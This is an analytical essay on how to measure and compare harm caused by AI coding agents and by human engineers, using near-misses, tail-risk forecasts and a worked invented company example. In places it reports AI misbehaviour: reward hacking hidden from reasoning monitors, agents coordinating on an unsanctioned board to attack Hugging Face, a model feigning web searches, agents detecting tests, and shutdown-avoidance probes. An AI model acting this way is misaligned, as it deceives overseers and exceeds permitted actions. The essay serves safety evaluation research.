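Serious harm from coding agents is rare in the available records. In the 20,574 sessions of *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, only 11 problems caused damage that was hard to reverse, which is too few to compare one agent with another. A more frequent event that predicted such damage would help, as near-crashes were meant to help in driving. To be useful, it would have to meet four conditions:

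- It happens often enough to count in a modest number of sessions.
- It shares a cause with the harm, so that whatever makes one more likely also makes the other more likely.
- Researchers can score it by the same rule for people and for agents.
- Someone has checked that it rises and falls with real harm.

Computer work offers several candidates. None seems to have passed the last condition, so the table covers only the first three.

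| Candidate | Frequent? | Shares a cause with harm? | Same rule for people and agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action stopped by a permission check | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the check is automatic |
| Change reverted soon afterwards | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| User interruption | Yes | Often not | No |
| Destructive command that hit a backup | Unknown | Yes | Yes, if both leave logs |

### Actions stopped by a permission check

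Many coding agents ask for the user's approval before running a command. If the user refuses a command that would have deleted important files, the refusal looks like a near-miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, but refusals would still be common enough to count. Sessions in *SWE-chat* averaged 59 agent actions, so a 3% refusal rate would give nearly two refusals per session if every action needed approval.

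Most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also suggests that approval can become a habit. That makes near-misses hard to interpret, because a user who refuses fewer dangerous commands has fewer near-misses but more harms. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands to each of two users. A careful user refuses eight, which gives eight near-misses and two harms. If the other user approves out of habit and refuses only one, there is one near-miss and nine harms.

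Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the quantities that this count mixes together:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity

The middle term depends on how much the system does without human oversight. In the example, both users face the same failures, but the chance that a failure causes harm is 0.2 for the careful user and 0.9 for the other. The careful user has four near-misses for every harm, and the other has one for every nine harms. A researcher who estimated this ratio from one user and applied it to the other would be wrong by a factor of 36.

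Counting every dangerous command an agent proposes, whether or not the user approves it, would give a measure that doesn't depend on how attentive the user is. But the count couldn't be compared with one for people, who leave no record of commands they considered and dropped. Refusals by automatic access controls are a more promising measure, because the log records the same refusal whether a person or an agent tries to open a folder that is closed to them. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* has already counted such attempts by agents. However, some refusals would come from mistyped names or out-of-date permissions, which have little to do with serious harm.

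Product changes also affect the count. Anthropic has now made auto mode, its alternative to manual review, the default on several plans. User refusals would presumably fall after such a change even if the agent proposed the same commands.

### Reverted changes and lucky escapes

Reverted changes are the easiest candidate to score the same way for humans and agents, because code histories record them for both. In the pull-request comparison described earlier, developers reverted between 6% and 15% of merged changes within 90 days, depending on the author.

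A reverted change isn't always a near-miss. Developers also revert changes that have already caused harm, such as taking a website down, and features they no longer want. Researchers could count only changes that developers reverted before release because of a fault. That count would rely on developers recording their reasons, and it would be higher for teams with thorough tests, because they would catch more faults before release.

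A destructive command that happens to hit a backup is closer to a near-crash, because the agent did everything needed to destroy the data and only luck prevented the loss. The cause is the same as in the harmful case. An access log can record the command whether a person or an agent ran it.

Nobody seems to know how common these commands are. If they were ten times as common as the hard-to-reverse damage in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the same sessions would contain about 110 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents could do lasting harm. A language model judged only 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions taken through the company's API to be irreversible, and these included legitimate actions such as emailing a customer.

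The definition would have to separate luck from care. An agent that confirms there is a backup before deleting a database has not had a near-miss. The agent's log may show this check, but a human programmer might already know that the backup exists, and the record would not show that. A company that starts backing up its databases every hour will also have more near-misses and fewer harms, even if its agents and staff behave as before. The safest count would include every unauthorised destructive command and record separately whether the data survived.

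### Why interruptions measure the user too

Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. Interruptions are frequent and easy to find in a log, but they make a poor surrogate because they can rise even as users give the agent more autonomy. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

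Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why they interrupt it more even though they trust it more. The same dangerous command could therefore appear as a refused prompt with a new user and as an interruption with an experienced one.

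A change in who uses the agent can look like a change in the agent. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If existing users interrupted 9% of turns, newcomers interrupted 5%, and both groups used the agent equally, the overall rate would fall from 9% to 7%, and the agent would look safer without having changed.

Comparing users with the same amount of experience wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% came from users who had enough help already,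 wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, none of which suggests danger.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it plausible that the agent had improved, but the drop in interventions alone doesn't show whether the agent needed less correction or staff were paying less attention.

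### Forecasting the worst case from each prompt's risk

Language models offer another way to measure closeness to harm. A model's reply to the same prompt varies, so a harmless reply may come from a prompt that would produce a harmful one once in 1,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Like time to collision, it can show how close a harmless event came to harm. Their method uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment:

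1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and estimate each one's probability *p* of producing the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000, the highest marks roughly the top 0.1% of prompts and the tenth highest the top 1%.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
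5. Extend the line to the share that matters at deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which traffic researchers use to extrapolate from near-misses to crashes. It implies that −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01. The factor is then two-thirds:

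| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt | Probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3.00 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 0.129 |

If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.010, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall to 0.044, about a third of its original value. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

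The fitted tail also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply across the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for larger sets. In a second group of tests, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. These tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job.

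The researchers reported errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, with a simpler forecast based on a log-normal distribution for comparison, the averages were:

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt for a specific harmful output | 50 times | 250 times |
| Chance of at least one such output, from 1,000 prompts | 20 times | 320 times |
| Worst system prompt for a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
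| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

For the worst prompt, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the fiftyfold average error comes mostly from a minority that missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

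Forecasts for the worst system prompt were less accurate in the cases where a developer would need them. On questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the average error rose from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 1.5. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model responds to open-ended prompts.

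Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In that test, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5.

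All the tests drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. After release, users find new applications and attackers change prompts that fail, so the riskiest prompts may be unlike anything in the sample. The tests also covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the sample, while a popular model receives billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but haven't tested it.

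Even a perfect forecast would cover only the agent, not the human it is compared with. Researchers can run a model on the same prompt 10,000 times from the same starting point, but they can't do this with a programmer, who remembers the first attempt.

### Work since 2025

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later reduced the number of replies needed to estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful one. They used importance sampling, the method that makes dangerous situations more common in driving simulations. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply by how probable it was under the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

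Ordinary sampling had already shown that a single reply can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most probable words. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Replacing one word with a synonym may therefore make a seemingly safe prompt much more likely to produce a harmful reply, so a measure of closeness to harm needs to cover many wordings of the same request. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on single replies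 from small models, not on agents.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 20% of those reach the target, the target's probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to the ones that passed. The researchers applied it to excessively long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 trials. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

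In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI replayed past conversations to forecast how often a model would show particular behaviours after release, then checked the forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay and the live system. Without them, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

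Agents are harder to replay because each action changes files or services that later actions depend on. OpenAI used about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and past responses, another model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replays still only count misbehaviour that occurs in them, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million replays.

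### What happens when a surrogate becomes a target

A surrogate works because it and the harm have a common cause. Once someone rewards a low count of the surrogate, people or agents may find ways to lower it without changing that cause. A driver whose insurer penalises hard braking can avoid it safely by leaving a longer gap, or dangerously by running a light that has just turned red. An agent trained to avoid refused permission prompts might stop proposing dangerous commands, or find commands that don't trigger a prompt.

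Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalised the reasoning itself. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

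A monitor that counted only the words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the signs in the solutions tracked the true number of shortcuts, there were 1.26 ÷ 0.39 = 3.2 times as many shortcuts for each such word by the end of the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google could detect the problem because it also measured shortcuts in the solutions, independently of what the model wrote about them.

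Tests of minor cheating could fail in the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. This is reassuring if minor cheating is a sign of larger problems, as the title states. If minor cheating and serious misconduct have the same cause, less of one should mean less of the other. But if a developer trained a model specifically not to cheat on small tasks, its behaviour on important ones might not have changed. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training, but a developer could still train a model on similar items.

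### The missing validation study

To find out whether any of these events predicts harm, researchers would need to count both the events and the harms across many deployments, such as companies or software projects. For each deployment, they would record how much the agent did, how many near-misses and harms met written definitions, which version of the agent was used and how closely people supervised it. No published study appears to have done this. Transluce rated the severity of misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions, but a session's log often ends before any damage appears, so data on harms would have to come from other records, such as reports of outages and lost data.

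A study of whether near-misses predict lasting damage would have to be large. Researchers could split deployments into two halves with equal activity, one with many near-misses and one with few, and compare the damage in each. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has 11 cases of lasting damage, which might divide 7 to 4. That ratio of 1.75 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 6, so near-misses could still be useless as a predictor. Anthropic's larger dataset has 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. At the same rate of damage, they would contain about 210 cases. If those divided 140 to 70, the ratio of 2 would have an interval from about 1.5 to 2.7, or somewhat wider if the cases clustered in a few deployments.

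Supervision would need particular attention because it determines how many failures turn into harm. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume that automatic halts and human approval would have cut the chance of a failure causing harm from 0.9 to about 0.15, and they say that estimates from real deployments are still needed. Comparing closely and loosely supervised deployments could mislead, since companies may test an agent more thoroughly before letting it work alone.

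A relation between near-misses and harms found in some deployments should then predict the harms in other deployments that the researchers set aside, and in the next version of the agent. To use near-misses to compare agents with people, researchers would also have to count near-misses and harms among people doing similar work. This is because the ratio of near-misses to harms may differ between people and agents, as it may between human drivers and automated cars.

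## How would a fair comparison of people and agents be built, and where would it fail?

Suppose a large software company wants to know whether its coding agents damage shared data more often than its engineers do. The company and its numbers are invented, but a real company could follow the same steps.

### From the claim to the count

Lin and colleagues recommend starting from the claim, and describe starting from the available data and looking for something to count as a recurring mistake. The company has years of database logs, but its claim covers only January to June. It claims that in those months its agents made unauthorised, irreversible changes to shared data at a different rate per change than engineers did when doing the same types of task with the same access rights. The claim does not cover whether the engineers' rate is an acceptable standard.

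An event has to meet three conditions:

- The change altered or deleted data that other people rely on.
- Nobody with authority over the data had approved the change in writing or given standing permission for it.
- No copy existed from which the company could restore the data.

A command that wipes 40 tables counts as one event, and reviewers record the amount of damage separately. Engineers sometimes get approval in conversation, which would leave some approved changes looking unauthorised in the log, so the company requires written approval from everyone for the six months. This may make the engineers slightly more careful than usual.

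The company also has to decide who made each change. Anthropic found that people and agents share the decisions in a typical coding session, so many changes come from both. The company gives its agents their own accounts and attributes a change to an agent if the agent ran the command without a person approving it. If an engineer approved the agent's exact command, the change goes into a separate group that counts towards neither rate.

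Studies of public code can't separate authors this cleanly, so some agent work may end up in the human group, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges. If agents made a tenth of the "human" changes, a true agent-to-human rate ratio of 2.25 would appear as 2.0.

The unit of exposure is a change, meaning everything one task does to one shared dataset, so splitting the work into smaller commands doesn't lower the rate. The company counts changes in the database log because pull requests would give a distorted picture of what agents do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that agents opening pull requests lean towards new features, while those saving changes directly to a project do more bug fixing.

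Finally, the company draws a random sample of the engineers' changes with the same mix of task types and access rights as the agents' changes. Standardising by group would be less practical because most groups would contain no events. Matching on access rights doesn't hide any caution by the agents, because the company decides who has access to what.

### Scoring both records with the author hidden

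A search rule flags every change that deletes or overwrites shared data without an approval on file. For each one, reviewers see the commands, the state of the data before and after, and any related messages about permission. Before the review, staff remove names, account types and exact times. They also remove the agent's written reasoning, because engineers leave no equivalent.

Reviewers may still recognise an agent from the style of its commands, so after scoring each case they guess whether a person or an agent made the change, and the company publishes how often they were right. Two people score every case independently. A language model would be cheaper, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that models used as judges favour models that resemble them.

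The company also needs to estimate how many events the search missed, so it plants 100 artificial events in a copy of each group's log. If the search finds all 100, it probably misses no more than 3% of similar events, though it could still miss a kind of event that nobody thought to plant. Reading a sample of unflagged changes would help little because events are so rare. If reviewers read 5,000 unflagged changes and found no events, the search could still be missing as many as 60 events per 100,000 changes, far more than either group's recorded rate.

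### Twice the rate, with a wide interval

| | Changes | Events | Events per 100,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 400,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Agents | 150,000 | 9 | 6 |

The rate ratio is 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0. With so few events, its 95% interval is wide:

factor = e^(1.96 × √(1/9 + 1/12)) ≈ 2.37

The interval runs from about 0.8 (2.0 ÷ 2.37) to 4.7 (2.0 × 2.37), so the agents could be slightly safer than the engineers or nearly five times as likely to destroy data. The company would need a little over three times as many changes from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1.

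This calculation assumes the events are independent. If five of the agents' nine events came from one badly configured project, the interval would widen to about 0.5 to 7.4.

The company publishes the counts, the rubric, the search rule, the cases where reviewers disagreed, and the results for changes with two authors. Outsiders can then repeat the calculation with different choices.

### What if some events never reached the record?

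Engineers with administrator rights can sometimes change data through tools that bypass the log. If half of the engineers' events went unrecorded, the true count would be 24, their rate would be 6 per 100,000, and the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. More generally, if *u* is the share of events missing from a group's record:

corrected ratio = 2.0 × (1 − *u* for engineers) ÷ (1 − *u* for agents)

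The company doesn't know *u*. One option is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes and work out the lowest and highest rates they allow. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how to calculate these bounds:

share known to be events ≤ true rate ≤ share known to be events + share with unknown outcome

Suppose the outcome is unknown for 1% of the engineers' changes, or 4,000. Their total could then be anywhere from 12 events, if none of those changes were events, to 4,012, or 1,003 per 100,000 changes, if all of them were. The rate ratio could be anywhere from 0.006 to 2.0. Collecting more changes wouldn't narrow this range if 1% of the new outcomes were also unknown. Bounds one percentage point wide are almost useless for an event that happens three times in 100,000, though they would be useful for one that happens half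 the time.

Researchers often assume that missing outcomes resemble recorded ones. Manski considers this rarely credible in observational data, and it seems especially doubtful here, since someone who has destroyed a database has a reason to leave the incident out of the log. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

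A compromise is to set a limit on underreporting. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) shows that bounds are uninformative without such a limit, and uses one to tighten them. If the agents' log is complete, the company gets these ranges:

| Largest share of engineers' events that could be missing | Possible rate ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 1.5 to 2.0 |
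| Half | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Three-quarters | 0.5 to 2.0 |

These ranges do not account for chance. With a limit of one-half, accounting for it widens the range to about 0.4 to 4.7. More data would reduce the widening due to chance, but only better records or another assumption could narrow the underlying range of 1.0 to 2.0.

Manski describes one such assumption, that different groups share the same true rate. Suppose the engineers work in two offices of equal size. One records 2 events per 100,000 changes and could be missing 60% of its events, so its true rate is between 2 and 5. The other records 4 and could be missing a third, so its true rate is between 4 and 6. If engineers in both offices destroy data equally often, their shared rate must be between 4 and 5, and the agents' rate is 1.2 to 1.5 times as high. This range is much narrower, but the assumption fails if one office has more careful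 engineers.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Even with complete records, the agents' higher rate might come from a difference in their work that the matching missed. For example, managers might give agents more urgent jobs. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a measure called the E-value for this problem. It is the smallest strength that an unmeasured factor would need, in its links with both the group and the outcome, to explain away the whole difference:

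E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1)) = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4

For ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse, so agents with half the engineers' rate would give the same E-value.

The formula comes from a limit on how much a hidden factor can distort a ratio. If urgent work is *a* times as common among the agents' changes, and urgency multiplies the risk of an event by *b*, then:

largest distortion = (*a* × *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

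If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, urgency could distort the ratio by a factor of at most 1.5, reducing it from 2.0 to no less than 1.33. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the distortion could reach 2.0, enough to remove the difference entirely. The E-value is the smallest value that *a* and *b* could both take and still remove the difference.

The E-value of 3.4 is for the estimate alone, so it doesn't account for chance. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating one for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Here the interval includes 1, so this second E-value is 1, which means the data are compatible with equal rates even without a hidden factor. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a review in which 33 of 87 articles gave the E-value only for the estimate. If the company reported only the 3.4, its weak result would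 look robust.

There is no universal threshold for a large E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur advise researchers to name the factors they are worried about and compare the E-value with the effects of factors they have measured. If changes to live databases were eight times as risky as other changes, an unmeasured factor with a strength of 3.4 would be quite plausible. The E-value doesn't account for missing data or misclassified events, so the company also needs the bounds. Srivastava and Sah propose using both methods on public databases of AI incidents.

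### Writing the assumptions down first

A company that sees its results before choosing the limit on missing events can pick the limit that suits it. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a specification of what has to be true for operational data to support a particular claim. It addresses five ways in which evidence and claim can fail to match:

| Mismatch | What the contract specifies | The company's entry |
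|---|---|---|
| Construct | What the evaluation is about, and why the event represents it | Respect for limits on shared data, measured by unauthorised, irreversible changes |
| Exposure | The opportunities for an event | Changes to shared data |
| Domain | Where the claim applies | Matched tasks at this company, January to June |
| Capture | How events enter the record and how reviewers classify them | Database logs, one rubric, hidden authors, at most half of engineers' events missing |
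| Governance | Who controls the data and the comparison | Outside reviewers have access to both logs and publish the result |

Writing the contract early also affects what the company records. If agents and engineers share accounts in January, nobody can reliably tell in July which of them made a given change. Lin and colleagues therefore treat readiness for evaluation as part of system design.

The contract is still only a concept. Lin and colleagues developed it from the case of automated driving, and they say its use in other fields needs further investigation. The contract also doesn't ensure that the assumptions written in it are true. For example, a company could state in advance that its logs miss no events and be wrong.

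OpenAI has already used part of this approach. For *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, its researchers registered three hypotheses and fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4. One hypothesis was that replaying conversations would forecast misbehaviour better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and they reported that the data did not support it. However, their forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release, which a stricter contract would have ruled out.

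### When agents fail together

Agents can fail together, like the robotaxis that stopped across Wuhan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

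Because the agents were coordinating, it is more accurate to count these 700 events as one incident, and the interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Treating them as independent would give an interval of only about 7% either way.

An average error rate can't show the risk of many agents failing together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of deleting shared data on a given day. If they fail independently, the company can expect about one deletion a day and will almost never see ten. If they all fail together on one day in 1,000, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 deletions happen on the same day. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore looks at the chance that several models fail together as well as at each model's own error rate.

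Different models often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of using several. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent errors would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The agents in the METR report also ran on several models, and they could influence each other through the message board.

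The company can partly fix its design by counting events with a common cause as one incident and reporting how many agents were involved. The interval would then reflect the uncertainty more accurately. But six months of logs may contain no mass failure, so the company would still have little idea how often to expect one.

### When agents recognise a test

OpenAI's researchers asked a model to tell evaluations from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional evaluation and 5.4% of real conversations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing models' awareness of being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and inducing that awareness made it less common.

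Suspecting a test doesn't always change agents' behaviour much. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different employees had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Those that suspected a test were about as deceptive as the others. Only 41 agents in that comparison suspected a test, so there could still be a modest effect.

The company largely avoids the problem by using logs of ordinary work for both people and agents. That isn't possible for work that agents don't yet do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks where companies probably don't use models yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details.

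### Work that people keep for themselves

People don't hand tasks to agents at random. Engineers at Anthropic tend to delegate work that is easy to check, unimportant or boring. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), testing and documentation made up 42.7% of core developers' agent pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to delegate simple tasks where serious defects are unlikely.

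Matching by task type removes only part of this difference. Two database clean-ups may look the same in the log even though the engineer gave one to an agent and kept the other because it seemed dangerous. The agents' rate would then come from safer work, and the ratio of 2.0 would be too low.

Random assignment would fix this for tasks that the company is willing to give to either group. The company would have to assign tasks straight from its queue, before engineers could hold any back, as they did in METR's productivity experiment. At the invented rates, the company would need about 820,000 changes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 82,000 per group would be enough if it counted every unauthorised destructive command, including those where a backup saved the data, and these were ten times as common.

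Some work would still have no match. Anthropic's staff said that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Other tasks are too sensitive to give to an agent, and a company shouldn't assign those at random just to complete a comparison.

### No equivalent of the mile

A programming task is a less consistent unit of comparison than a mile driven, because the task can change depending on who does it. Some developers told METR they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents. Others said the finished work differed in quality, for example in the amount of documentation or the number of tests.

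The choice of unit also changes the result in the worked example. If agents make twice as many changes to shared data as engineers to finish the same piece of work, a ratio of 2.0 per change becomes 4.0 per finished piece. The company can report both ratios, and an outsider can use whichever suits the decision at hand.

This is enough for a narrow claim about shared data, but it doesn't provide a common unit for deleted data, leaked passwords and false reports. The company therefore couldn't combine them into a single rate showing whether agents are safer than engineers.

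### Harm that an average hides

Rates also count small and large losses equally. If every event in the worked example costs $10,000, the expected loss per change is 30 cents for engineers and 60 cents for agents. If agents also cause a loss as large as Knight Capital's $440 million once in every 100 million changes, their expected loss rises by $4.40 per change, more than seven times the 60 cents from ordinary events. Yet the company's 150,000 agent changes would have only about a 0.15% chance of including such a loss.

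Recording how much damage each event causes helps the company measure ordinary damage, but it could not practically collect enough logs to measure a loss this rare. It would do better to limit what any one account can destroy and to keep backups that neither agents nor engineers can delete. It could also test whether agents can get around those limits, although the agents might recognise the test.
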